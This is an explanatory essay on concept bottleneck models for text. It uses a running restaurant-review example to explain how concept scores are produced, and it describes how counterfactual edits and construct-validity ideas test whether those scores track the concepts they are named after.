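# Counterfactual text edits as tests of whether language-model concept scores track their concepts

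## Concept scores and how language models produce them

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as a star rating for a restaurant review or "real" or "fake" for a news story. The most accurate classifiers are large neural networks, which compute the label using thousands of internal numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. A concept bottleneck model (a bottleneck model, for short) is a classifier with a readable intermediate stage. First, a *scorer* turns the text into a short list of numbers or categories, called *concept scores*, each indicating how far one named concept, such as "slow service", is present in the text. Then a simple predictor computes the label from the concept scores alone. The design comes from image classification, where experts had to draw up the concepts by hand. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text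 Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, were among those who applied it to text, using a language model instead of experts to draw up the concepts.

Write x for the text and s₁(x), …, s_K(x) for its K concept scores. If the label is a number, the predictor can be a weighted sum:

y = b + w₁·s₁(x) + w₂·s₂(x) + … + w_K·s_K(x)

Here b is a baseline and each w is a weight learned from labelled texts. For a yes-or-no label, *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) passes the same kind of sum through a sigmoid, a curve that converts any number into a probability. In both cases a concept's contribution to a prediction is its weight times its score, and the list of contributions is the explanation.

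The review "The pasta was superb, but we waited an hour for our plates" can be scored for three concepts, good food, slow service and high prices. The reviewer describes the first two but never mentions money, so a careful person who writes 1 for "present" and 0 otherwise would give the scores 1, 1 and 0. Suppose a model with illustrative weights predicts the star rating by starting at 3, adding 1 for good food, and subtracting 0.8 for slow service and 0.5 for high prices. The prediction is 3 + 1 − 0.8 = 3.2, which rounds to three stars. If the scorer wrongly marks high prices as present too, perhaps because annoyed diners often complain about the bill, the prediction falls to 2.7. This still rounds to three stars, but the explanation now includes a complaint about prices that the reviewer didn't make.

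A lot depends on what produces the scores. Developers of text bottlenecks have mostly produced them with a prompted language model, a similarity between embeddings, or a trained readout.

### A language model prompted with the concept's definition

The Text Bottleneck Model of Ludan and colleagues stores each concept as a record containing a name, a description, a question, the permitted answers, a guide to when each answer applies, and a table that turns answers into numbers. In their sample record for product reviews, "Build Quality", the answer "positive" scores +1, "negative" scores −1, and "uncertain" and "not applicable" both score 0. GPT-4 receives the record and the text, but no labelled examples of the concept. It copies out the relevant snippets, reasons over them and chooses one permitted answer, which the table converts into the score.

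A record for slow service might map "slow" to +1 and "prompt" to −1. For the pasta review, the snippet would be the hour's wait and the score would be +1. High prices would be marked "not applicable" and scored 0. The scorer also outputs 0 when the review is vague or mixed, or when GPT-4's reply is too garbled for the program to extract an answer, so the predictor cannot distinguish these cases from a review that never mentions the concept.

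Feng and colleagues use a simpler format, in which each concept is a yes-or-no question. (Most of their method is for choosing the questions: a language model proposes candidates, and a statistical procedure keeps or rejects them according to how well they help predict the label.) For hospital notes, one question is whether the note mentions the patient being uninsured. The language model reads the note and a list of such questions, and returns 1 or 0 for each, or a probability where the answer is not clearly yes or no. It mostly returned ones and zeros, but the exceptions can be sensible. Given a picture of a dog in rainbow wings and a question about vibrant feathers, the model answered 0.5, with the explanation that the colours were there but the wings had no feathers. Because a language model writes its reply from left to right, its answer to the fifth question on the list depends on its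 first four answers as well as on the note.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a finer scale, on which a language model grades concepts from 1 to 5. These grades are used to evaluate concept assignments and are not fed to a predictor. The lowest grade explicitly covers text that only uses related vocabulary, so a review praising the "priceless" view would get a 1 for high prices.

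Ludan and colleagues tested how well prompted scores agree with people's by having students answer the same concept questions as GPT-4, a 2023 model, about the same texts. On restaurant reviews, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the students' was 0.814 for the median concept, and the answers matched exactly 89% of the time. On fake news, the figures fell to 0.317 and 55%. Much of the drop came from concepts such as "Fact Checking", where GPT-4 would rate a text as fact-checkable without having any outside source to check it against. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports 92% accuracy for prompted classifiers of two rather vague concepts, ambition and envy, against the majority vote of four annotators on a few hundred generated examples of each.

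Agreement of this sort is evidence, but it is limited because complaints in ordinary reviews tend to occur together. People who waited an hour also tend to dislike the noise and the bill, so a scorer that responds to general displeasure will often agree with human raters about slow service without picking up anything specific to the service. The scores also usually come without any indication of how uncertain they are. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticises existing bottlenecks for ignoring the uncertainty in concept labels made by language models, which raises the risk of errors from hallucination.

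### Similarity between embeddings

Asking a language model about every concept in every text gets expensive. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, put the bill for one dataset of 560,000 texts and 476 concepts at about 267 million calls. Their cheaper route uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The network processes the review and the phrase naming the concept separately, and the score is the dot product of the two lists (multiply them entry by entry, then add up):

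s_k(x) = E(c_k) · E(x)

where c_k is the phrase, such as "high prices", and E is the embedding network. The output is a single number on a continuous scale, with no snippet and no reasoning attached. No question or answer guide goes in, either, so the phrase alone has to carry the whole definition. A restaurant review and the phrase "high prices" share a topic, which means that the pasta review will probably not score exactly zero, and nothing in the formula marks the point below which a concept counts as unmentioned. Embeddings also tend to be weak on negation.

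In *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026) predict labels from such similarities alone. Sun and colleagues use the similarities only as training targets. They attach a concept layer, with one output per concept, to a pretrained language model and train the two together until the layer's outputs resemble the similarities. At prediction time, these outputs are the concept scores, and the embedding network is not used. Sun and colleagues also set every negative output to zero, because a negative value could mean either that the concept is absent or that the text expresses its opposite.

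Before that training, Sun and colleagues apply a "correction" step that seems to undermine the scores as measures of the concepts they name. ChatGPT generated the concepts class by class, so each belongs to one label, as good food does to positive reviews and slow service to negative ones. The step sets a target to 0 if its concept belongs to a class other than the text's true label. Accuracy on Yelp reviews then rises from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above an ordinary fine-tuned classifier. For example, if the pasta review is positive, the target for slow service becomes 0 despite the hour's wait. If it is negative, the target for good food becomes 0 despite the superb pasta, while high prices keeps any positive similarity it had. Training on such targets encourages the layer to signal a concept only when the text as a whole looks like that concept's class.

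However, the same paper has evidence that the layer picks up more than the class. When Sun and colleagues switched off the output for "Overpriced", the predictions for 2,726 test reviews flipped from negative to positive. A separate model, which judges whether one text implies another, found a complaint about price in 2,162 (79%) of those reviews, so the output is clearly related to price. But the output had also contributed to the negative predictions for the other 564, in which the checking model found no strong sign of overpricing.

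### A readout trained on machine-made labels

A readout is a small trained layer that converts a language model's internal representation of a text into concept scores. The concept layer just described is a readout trained on embedding similarities. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, train theirs on category labels instead. A pretrained model such as BERT turns the review into a vector, a linear layer followed by a sigmoid converts that into concept scores, and a second linear layer converts the scores into a rating. The readout learns whatever distinguishes texts with one label from texts with another, without being given a definition of a concept such as slow service, or even its name.

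The labels alone therefore define the concepts. Some labels come from people. For the rest, Tan and colleagues give ChatGPT three human-labelled examples, one each of "positive", "negative" and "unknown", followed by a new review and the concept to judge. ChatGPT also suggested extra concepts, including Price and Waiting Time. Where human labels were available for comparison, ChatGPT's accuracy was 77.9% on food and 78.7% on service. On film reviews, its lowest accuracy was 60.5%, for emotional arousal. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) have since built a text bottleneck that uses concept labels from a small language model and no human labels.

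If a fifth of the labels are wrong, the effect on the readout depends on which ones. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows this for image classifiers. Label errors unrelated to the features that the readout receives tend to cancel out during training. With 25% random noise in the concept labels, the readout still got 98% of concepts right. Systematic errors do not cancel out. If the labeller reports a boat whenever there is water, the readout learns to detect water and outputs the result under the name "boat". A labeller of reviews would make the same kind of error if it marked Price as negative whenever the writer sounded cross. The overall accuracy of ChatGPT's labels cannot show whether its mistakes are of this kind.

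Accuracy is a particularly weak check for concepts that rarely come up. In the restaurant data of Tan and colleagues, the label for Price is "unknown" in 84.7% of texts, and the label for Waiting Time is "unknown" in 85.5%. A readout that always output "unknown" would be right about 85% of the time on both, but it would miss every wait in the collection, including the hour's wait in the pasta review.

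By default, Tan and colleagues also train the readout and the rating predictor jointly, minimising the error on the rating plus a multiple of the error on the concepts. They chose joint training because it gave the best results on both ratings and concepts. It also pushes the readout towards numbers that help predict the rating, whether or not they fit the concept. Feng and colleagues consider this leakage of label information especially severe under joint training. They give the example of a bird with a grey head but no grey breast. A person would score "grey breast" as 0, but a continuous scorer might output 0.2 because of the grey head, and the predictor can exploit that extra information.

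Some developers train models without concept labels. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) let the concepts form during training on the task, then name each one from the phrases and texts that activate it most. They warn that claims of interpretability should not rest only on plausible names.

### What label accuracy leaves open

Reports on bottleneck models lead with label accuracy, which is often high but is very weak evidence that the scores measure the concepts they are named after. Training fits the predictor's weights to whatever numbers the scorer outputs, so any numbers that preserve enough information about the input can produce accurate labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concepts in an image classifier with random projections, which have no meaning, and came close to the accuracy of the same number of named concepts. In another of their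 tests, on pictures of simple shapes, one bottleneck labelled every image correctly, but applying the correct concept-to-label rule to the same concept scores gave the right label only 4% of the time, where guessing gets about 3%. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found something similar in photographs of faces. Bottlenecks with machine-made concept labels reached label F1 scores (a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.95 to 0.99. On a measure of how well their concept scores separated images with a concept from images without it, they reached only 0.32 to 0.51, against 0.75 for a bottleneck trained on human concept labels. A prompted text scorer that can only answer +1, 0 or −1 can pass less extra information to the predictor than these image models can, so the numbers should not carry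 over directly, but optimizing for label accuracy still favours any scores that help predict the label, whatever they measure. When Ludan and colleagues built their restaurant model five times, the two most accurate versions both contained concepts that come close to restating the rating, such as "Overall Restaurant Quality".

An edit test examines the scores themselves. For example, a researcher could change the wait in the pasta review from an hour to five minutes, leave every other word alone, and score both versions. If the slow service score drops while the good food and high prices scores stay the same, then for this text and this edit the scores change as their names suggest. This is roughly what it means for a score to track its concept.

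## What it means for a score to track its concept

Suppose a researcher reverses the meaning of the second clause of the pasta review, changing "The pasta was superb, but we waited an hour for our plates" to "The pasta was superb, and our plates came within five minutes". The table below shows invented scores for both versions from a scorer that returns numbers between 0 and 1.

| Concept | Score before | Score after | Change | Score gap | Size of change ÷ gap |
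|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow service | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Good food | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

The score gap is the average score of texts that have the concept minus the average score of texts that lack it. Dividing each of the two changes by this gap puts them on a common scale.

This is a *target edit* for slow service because the researcher means to change that concept. The slow service score should fall. The same edit is a *nuisance edit* for good food, meaning an edit that should change some other attribute but not the concept being tested. The good food score should have stayed near 0.9, since the words about the pasta are identical in both versions.

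*Responsiveness* is how far a score moves in the right direction under target edits, and *selectivity* is how little it moves under nuisance edits. A score *tracks* its concept, over a stated range of texts and edits, if it is both responsive and selective. A full test needs both kinds of edit for each concept, but the table has only one kind for each. The slow service score moved when the service changed, but it might also move if the pasta became bland and the wait stayed at an hour. The good food score moved under a nuisance edit, and nobody has yet tested it with target edits.

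### Averaging over many edits

One pair of texts could be a fluke, so researchers average over many. Write (x, x′) for a text and its edited version, and s_k for the score of concept k. Over n target edits, responsiveness is

R_k = (1/n) · Σ d · [s_k(x′) − s_k(x)]

where d is +1 if the edit should raise the score and −1 if it should lower it. The pasta review contributes −1 × (0.3 − 0.8) = 0.5 to this average for slow service.

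An average of 0.5 could mean that every score moved by 0.5, or that half moved by 1 and the other half did not move. The share of pairs that move the right way is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. This measure also suits scorers that can only answer +1, 0 or −1. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, use similar shares to test prompted language models that judge whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They define sensitivity as the share of verdicts that change under edits that should change them, and invariance as the share that stay the same under edits that should not. Sensitivity also counts verdicts that move the wrong way, so the share that move the right way is a stricter measure.

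Testing a continuous score requires a cut-off for how large a change counts as movement. A high cut-off makes any scorer look selective and unresponsive, and a low one does the opposite. Chen and colleagues faced a similar choice when they turned graded answers into verdicts. They tried a range of cut-offs for each judge and compared judges only at those where invariance was at least 0.90.

For nuisance edits there are two useful averages over the m pairs:

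signed mean = (1/m) · Σ e · [s_k(x′) − s_k(x)]

mean absolute change = (1/m) · Σ |s_k(x′) − s_k(x)|

Here e is +1 if the edit moves the nuisance towards the value that usually accompanies the concept, and −1 if the edit moves it away from that value. Slow service usually comes with complaints about the food, so when testing a score for slow service, e is +1 for edits that make the food worse. A clearly positive signed mean indicates that the score partly measures what usually accompanies the concept. A selective score has both averages close to zero.

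The good food score in the table fell by 0.2 after the edit. This is surprising because good food usually goes with prompt service, so a scorer that responded to the review's general happiness should have scored the food higher. Perhaps the original "but" made the praise for the pasta stand out against the wait, and the "and" that replaced it did not. If the same kind of edit to a second review raises its good food score by 0.2, the two changes cancel and the signed mean is zero, while the mean absolute change is 0.2.

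Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested readouts of service sentiment on restaurant reviews with edited food comments. For readouts trained on data in which opinions of food and service were unrelated, the median signed change was 0.07 of the score gap and the median absolute change was 0.25. Someone who compares restaurants by averaging scores over thousands of reviews should care more about the signed figure, because opposite errors also cancel in those averages. Someone who reads the explanation of a single prediction needs the absolute figure, because there is no averaging to cancel the error.

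The absolute figure counts random noise as movement. If a prompted model's score for the same text varies from run to run with a standard deviation of σ, and the noise is normally distributed, the average absolute difference between two runs is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. With σ = 0.05, an edit that changed nothing would appear to move the score by about 0.056 on average. Embedding comparisons and trained readouts normally give the same output for the same text, but rewording a text tends to shift their outputs slightly even when the meaning stays the same.

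*Placebo edits* measure this background movement. They change the wording without changing any attribute of interest, such as by swapping "plates" for "dishes", and the mean absolute change they produce is the noise floor. A nuisance edit that moves the score no further than a placebo gives no evidence of a problem. Researchers should compare the two figures rather than subtract one from the other, because noise inflates the absolute change a lot when the true change is zero but hardly at all when it is large. The placebo should also alter about as much text as the edit it's compared with. Klein's placebo floor on the restaurant reviews was 0.06, far below 0.25, but the placebos were synonym swaps and the food edits were larger rewrites by people, so some of the difference may come from the amount of rewriting.

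Dividing by the score gap makes scorers with different scales comparable. Embedding similarities might all lie between 0.2 and 0.4, while a prompted scorer uses the whole range from −1 to +1, so a raw change of 0.1 is large for one and small for the other. After division, a value of 1 means that the edit moved the score as far as the average difference between texts with the concept and texts without it. The 0.25 for good food means that speeding up the service moved the score a quarter of the way to that of a review without good food. The result is unreliable for scorers that barely separate the two groups, since a gap near zero can turn a trivial change into a huge one. Klein therefore analyses only readouts that predict the concept well, and also checks the results by dividing by a standard deviation instead.

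Responsiveness and selectivity should be reported separately, because a scorer can be perfect on one and fail completely on the other. A scorer that outputs 0.8 for every text is perfectly selective, and one that changes its answer after every edit is perfectly responsive, but both are useless. Chen and colleagues prove that a judge can have any combination of invariance (selectivity) and sensitivity (responsiveness). The seven judges they tested averaged 0.945 for invariance and 0.319 for sensitivity. A plain average would give both useless scorers 0.5. A harmonic mean would be better, since it would give them both 0, but it would still give the same grade to a judge with 0.9 selectivity and 0.4 responsiveness, which misses real changes, as to one with those values swapped, which reacts to irrelevant changes.

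### Why accuracy cannot settle the matter

Edits are a lot of work, and a researcher who has human labels for slow service might prefer to check whether the scores predict those labels. Klein has a short argument that this isn't enough, even when the prediction is perfect. Let T be 1 if a review complains of slow service and 0 if it doesn't. Let N be 1 if it complains of bad food and 0 if it doesn't. Now compare two scores:

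s₁ = T

s₂ = T + aN, with 0 < a < 1

With a = 0.5, the four possible kinds of review get these scores:

| Review | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt service, good food | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt service, bad food | 0 | 0.5 |
| Slow service, good food | 1 | 1 |
| Slow service, bad food | 1 | 1.5 |

Under s₂, every review with slow service scores at least 1, and every other review scores at most a, which is less than 1. So s₂, like s₁, ranks all the reviews with slow service above all the others. Both scores therefore have a perfect AUROC, a standard accuracy measure equal to the probability that a random text with the concept outscores a random text without it. A cut-off between a and 1 would also classify every review correctly with either score. But an edit that makes the food bad without changing the wait raises s₂ by a and leaves s₁ unchanged.

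Target edits do not separate the two scores either, because reversing the service while keeping the food fixed changes both by exactly 1. Only the nuisance edit distinguishes them. The difference matters in a bottleneck model because the predictor multiplies the score itself by a weight, so with s₂, part of a complaint about food would enter the prediction labeled as "slow service".

The score gap has to come from a balanced set of texts. Suppose 90% of slow reviews complain about the food, but only 10% of prompt ones do. Then s₂ averages 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45 for slow reviews and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for prompt ones, a gap of 1.4. Dividing by 1.4 shrinks the nuisance change from 0.5 to 0.36 and a full response to the target from 1 to 0.71. If food complaints are equally common in both groups, the gap is 1 and neither figure is distorted. Klein computes the gap on texts weighted to have this balance.

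This argument applies to graded scores. A scorer that can only answer yes or no can't add the extra 0.5, and if it answers correctly for all four kinds of review, it will also answer correctly before and after a food edit, as long as the edited review resembles the others. But ordinary test sets contain few mixed reviews, meaning those with slow service and good food or prompt service and bad food. If slow and prompt reviews are equally common and food complaints follow the 90% and 10% pattern, a scorer that detects bad food and calls it slow service is right 90% of the time. Testing on the mixed reviews alone would expose that scorer, but a score for *good* food would pass, because it ranks every slow review in that set above every prompt one. Klein uses accuracy on such reversed cases as a stress test and says that, for this reason, it isn't a measure of validity.

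Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how much accuracy linear readouts of an image classifier can get from a concept's companions. To detect horses, for example, they trained an ordinary readout and collected pictures without horses that it wrongly classified as horses. They then trained a second readout with these pictures as its examples of "horse", so it was trained on no pictures of horses. Across 148 kinds of object, the ordinary readouts averaged 81% accuracy and the second kind averaged 74%, where guessing would get 50%. The second kind therefore got about three quarters of the ordinary readouts' margin over guessing without any examples of the concept.

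The ordinary readouts did not necessarily get three quarters of their margin this way, since two readouts can be right about the same picture for different reasons. Their directions did overlap a good deal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 would mean identical directions. Each readout learned from only 100 pictures, so the figures are a poor guide to prompted text scorers. For those, *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) discusses language models that rate survey answers and reaches the same general view, that agreement with human annotators is necessary for a valid measurement but does not guarantee one.

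### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long faced this problem. They cannot observe a person's anxiety directly, so they have no right answers to check an anxiety test against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed judging such a test by whether its scores relate to other observations as a theory of anxiety predicts. They called the postulated attribute a construct, and *construct validity* concerns whether a test measures it.

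In one of Cronbach and Meehl's illustrations, scores on a test correlate with how much students sweat when told that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. The scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, which supports the anxiety reading. Their correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which counts against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl also describe a more active method, in which the experimenter induces a change in a person, as a target edit does in a text, and checks whether the test registers it.

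Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished two kinds of evidence. *Convergent validity* is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same trait. A test lacks *discriminant validity* if it correlates too highly with tests meant to measure something else. Their classic example is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its subtests on remembering faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness, so the results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

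Campbell and Fiske also mention an early example of the "halo effect", in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. That seems far too high, which suggests that a general impression of each teacher influenced both ratings. A scorer that marks service as slow whenever the writer sounds unhappy makes the same mistake.

Responsiveness is a form of convergent evidence, and selectivity is a form of discriminant evidence. Edits have an advantage over correlations when concepts tend to occur together. Slow service and bad food are often found in the same restaurants, so accurate scores for them *should* correlate across ordinary reviews, and it's hard to say how much correlation is too much. Klein's criterion avoids this difficulty because the test is whether the score depends on the nuisance when the target is held fixed, as it is in a successful nuisance edit.

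An example in *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong without edits. Li and colleagues computed a gratitude score from embeddings and checked how well other features of the texts predicted it. Weighted word counts, meant to capture topic, explained 78% of the variation in the score, and they conclude that nuisance attributes largely account for it. But I'd be suspicious of a gratitude score that word counts could *not* predict, because people mostly express gratitude with words such as "thanks".

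An edit could separate the two explanations by changing a comment's subject while keeping the thanks. Li and colleagues argue that a measure needs this kind of counterfactual check. They found little discriminant evidence in 17 influential papers that proposed text measures of social concepts. One paper fully established convergent validity, and none fully established discriminant validity.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define validity by causation instead of correlation. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. This is close to the logic of an edit test, in which someone varies the attribute and records the score. Taken literally, the definition requires only responsiveness. Slow service causes variation in both s₁ and s₂, so both scores would count as valid, and the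 requirement of selectivity has to come from elsewhere.

Selectivity also can never be fully established. Campbell and Fiske point out that a researcher can show that a measure of trait A overlaps little with particular measures of B and C, but never that it is distinct from all other traits. A score for slow service that doesn't respond to comments about the food might still respond to comments about noise or the bill, or to the length of the review. Any claim of selectivity therefore needs a list of the nuisances the researcher tested.

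### From score changes to a conclusion

To get from a set of score changes to the conclusion that a score tracks its concept, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The target edits changed the concept, and the nuisance edits left it alone.
2. The edits changed nothing else relevant to the score.
3. The researcher fixed the expected response before seeing the scores.
4. The edited texts represent the texts of interest.

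If a score doesn't move as expected, the scorer may be at fault, but so may any of the premises behind that expectation. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about failed predictions in psychological testing.

In the pasta review, the edit clearly changed the concept, since few people would call five minutes slow. Replacing only "an hour" with "five minutes" might not have changed it, because "but we waited five minutes for our plates" still sounds like a complaint. Edits that fail to change the concept make good scorers look bad. When three annotators checked the 288 edits that Chen and colleagues had intended to make a claim overreach, a majority confirmed the intended direction for 246. If the other 42 had stayed in the test and left the correct verdict unchanged, a perfect judge would have had a measured sensitivity of only 85%.

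The edit also made the text more cheerful as a whole, so a score for general displeasure would have fallen along with the slow service score. This is hard to avoid when editing the service, because slow service is one of the writer's complaints. The remedy is a separate nuisance edit, such as "The pasta was bland, and we waited an hour for our plates". This edit should raise a score for general displeasure but leave a score for slow service unchanged.

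The drop in the good food score might be reasonable. Pasta that arrives within five minutes may have been cooked in advance, and a careful reader could take that as weak evidence of worse food. If so, the edit slightly changed the evidence about food, and the score should have dropped. The researcher could check this by asking people to rate the food in both versions, or avoid the problem by writing "fifteen minutes" instead.

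The pre-cooked pasta explanation was proposed only after the score had fallen. If the score had risen, someone could have explained that prompt service is a sign of a well-run kitchen, and with enough imagination any result can be explained this way. Cronbach and Meehl warn against presenting such rationalisations as validation, and require fresh data to test a revised interpretation. A researcher who had predicted that the good food score would stay within the noise floor should therefore record a failure, then test the new explanation on new edits.

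Researchers should also predict how far a score will move. The slow service score correctly fell, but only to 0.3, while a person who answers only 1 or 0 would give the edited review a 0. Researchers should decide in advance whether 0.3 is low enough and which edits to count. Chen and colleagues decided beforehand to drop any type of edit on which their annotators' agreement was below 0.75. Two of their five types of nuisance edit, both of which lengthened the text, fell below that level, so they dropped them before they could affect the results.

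Finally, the pasta review is an unusually easy test because it's short, gives each concept its own clause, and mentions the wait outright. A scorer could pass the test on hundreds of such reviews and still miss the complaint in "we had finished the wine by the time the starters came". Discarding faulty edits can make the problem worse, because texts that are easy to edit cleanly are more likely to be kept. Klein acknowledges that the accepted pairs in that study may be a selective subset. The number of pairs can also be misleading, since ten edits of one review are much weaker evidence than one edit of each of ten reviews. Chen and colleagues account for this by resampling the original sentences together with all their edits when estimating uncertainty.

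## What adding, removing, negating or reversing a concept should do to the score

How a score should respond to an edit depends on what the edit does to the evidence in the text and which differences the scorer's scale can express. In the pasta review example, an editor can add a complaint about slow service to a version that doesn't mention the service, delete every mention of slow service, deny that the service was slow, or say that it was fast. The last three edits all remove the complaint, but after a deletion the reader doesn't know how fast the service was, while after a denial the reader knows that it wasn't slow.

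Only some scales preserve this difference. On a present/absent scale, which Feng and colleagues use, a text scores 1 if it supports the concept and 0 otherwise. A positive/negative/unknown scale separates texts that support the concept, texts that contradict it and texts with no evidence either way. A graded scale adds degrees, and the one in the table runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no evidence. The first edit starts from "The pasta was superb", and the other three start from the full pasta review.

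| Edit | Text after the edit | Present/absent | Positive/negative/unknown | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | The pasta was superb, but we waited an hour for our plates | 0 → 1 | unknown → positive | rises from about 0 |
| Delete | The pasta was superb | 1 → 0 | positive → unknown | falls to about 0 |
| Deny | The pasta was superb, and we did not have to wait | 1 → 0 | positive → negative | falls below 0 |
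| Assert the opposite | The pasta was superb, and our plates came within minutes | 1 → 0 | positive → negative | falls below 0, at least as far as after the denial |

The scores for good food and high prices should stay the same in every row.

Denying a concept and not mentioning it both score 0 on the present/absent scale, but they score differently on the other two scales. Suppose the editor adds "and we did not have to wait" to a review that doesn't mention the service. A present/absent score for slow service should stay at 0, so a scorer fails if the word "wait" raises its score. A positive/negative/unknown score should change from unknown to negative.

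The scale also affects the averages. On the +1, 0, −1 scale used by Ludan and colleagues, deleting a mention of slow service should lower the slow service score by 1, and replacing it with a denial should lower the score by 2. A perfect scorer would therefore have a responsiveness of 1 on a test made of deletions and 2 on a test made of denials, so a study that uses both should report them separately.

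Even on one scale, the wording of the concept can change the right answer. If the question is "Does the review mention slow service?", the answer for "the service was not slow" is arguably yes, so negating the complaint should leave the score at 1. Asking "Does the review describe the service as slow?" avoids this problem because the answer is then no.

Treating an unmentioned concept as absent is more reasonable for some kinds of text than for others. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that labels radiology reports for 14 observations, such as fractures. It outputs 1 for an observation the report affirms, 0 for one it denies, "u" for one it is uncertain about, and a blank for one it doesn't mention. In their summary of the training data, however, the positive, uncertain and negative shares add up to 100% for every observation, so the negatives must include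 the blanks. This makes some sense for X-rays because, as *CLEAR* (2025) points out, radiologists often leave negative findings out of their reports. Diners have no such convention, so one who doesn't mention noise may still have eaten in a very loud room. In *CLEAR*, radiologists choose a label for each condition and separately mark whether the report mentions it, which keeps unmentioned conditions distinct from denied ones.

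### CEBaB as a model case

The best existing example of edits with known expected responses is CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built it to compare methods for explaining classifiers, but its design also suits tests of concept scores. They started with 2,299 OpenTable reviews and paid crowdworkers to edit them. For each edit, the worker had to make one aspect of the review (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unknown, and keep everything else constant. The originals and edits together made 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each text on each aspect, and five gave it an overall star rating.

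One toy example in CEBaB is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." To make service positive, the editor makes the waiter friendly, and to make it unknown, the editor leaves the waiter out. The labels for food, ambiance and noise should not change. Two versions of a review form an *edit pair* if their labels differ on only one aspect. For service, CEBaB has 851 pairs labeled negative and positive, 857 labeled negative and unknown, and 938 labeled positive and unknown.

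CEBaB's labels describe the reviewer's opinion of an aspect, so the hour's wait makes service *negative*, and a researcher testing a score for slow service would have to flip the sign. When one text in a pair is labeled *unknown*, going from that text to the other is an addition, and going back is a deletion. Denials and opposites are harder to separate, since "the waiter wasn't rude" and "the waiter was friendly" both make service *positive*. Testing denials would require sorting the positive edits by hand or writing new ones.

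Tan and colleagues trained their restaurant bottleneck model on CEBaB's labels, so a fair test of it would use reviews with no version in its training data. Abraham and colleagues make this possible by keeping all versions of a review together when they divide the data for training and testing.

The majority label matched the goal for 99% of the workers' edits, but a majority needs only three of the five votes, and some votes were close. In one edit, the worker removed a complaint about disgusting food, leaving only praise for the staff, and two of the five labellers marked the food as positive. They may have inferred good food from the cheerful tone, which is the mistake edit tests are supposed to catch in scorers. "The food was average, but the service was terrible" got three negative votes for food, one unknown and one positive. After a worker changed "average" to "above average", all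 five votes were positive. For a graded score, vote shares are a better guide than the majority label to how far the score should move, because they distinguish a unanimous change from a narrow one.

### Where the expected response is unclear

If an editor softens the complaint to "the kitchen may have been a bit slow", a graded score should fall only part of the way. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, measured how such words change the sentiment of short phrases. Annotators picked the most positive and most negative of four words or phrases at a time, and their choices gave each item a score from −1 to +1. Negators such as "not" lowered the scores of positive words by 0.926 on average, while modals such as "might be" lowered them by 0.317. This suggests that a hedge should have about a third of the effect of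 a denial, although short phrases are only a rough guide to whole reviews. A present/absent scale can't record a partial effect, so the researcher must either decide whether a hedged concept counts as present or leave hedged edits out of the test.

It also matters what the hedge applies to. An example report in *CheXbert* (2020) describes new lung opacities as "suspicious for aspiration". The cause is uncertain but the opacities are definitely there, so the correct label for lung opacity is positive. Similarly, the hedge in "we waited an hour, possibly because of the wedding party upstairs" should not change the slow service score.

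Other people's opinions can also cause confusion. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) includes tests of sentiment software in which the author's view should outweigh other people's and a current view should outweigh an earlier one. By the same reasoning, "a friend had warned us about slow service, but our plates came within minutes" should score as prompt service. "My brother waited an hour here last week" is less clear. It should score as slow service if the concept is what the text reveals about the restaurant, but if the concept is the reviewer's own experience, the answer is unknown. Whoever defines the concept has to settle this before anyone runs the test. A hypothetical wait, as in "On a Saturday we would have waited an hour", should not score as slow service unless the definition covers other days.

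Concepts that a text implies rather than states mainly complicate deletions. A Microsoft team that worked with Ribeiro and colleagues proposed testing sentences such as "There was no AC", which is a complaint only if the reader expects air conditioning. If a review mentions an hour's wait and also says that the diners had finished the wine by the time the starters came, deleting only the mention of the hour's wait leaves good evidence of slow service. A present/absent score should then stay at 1.

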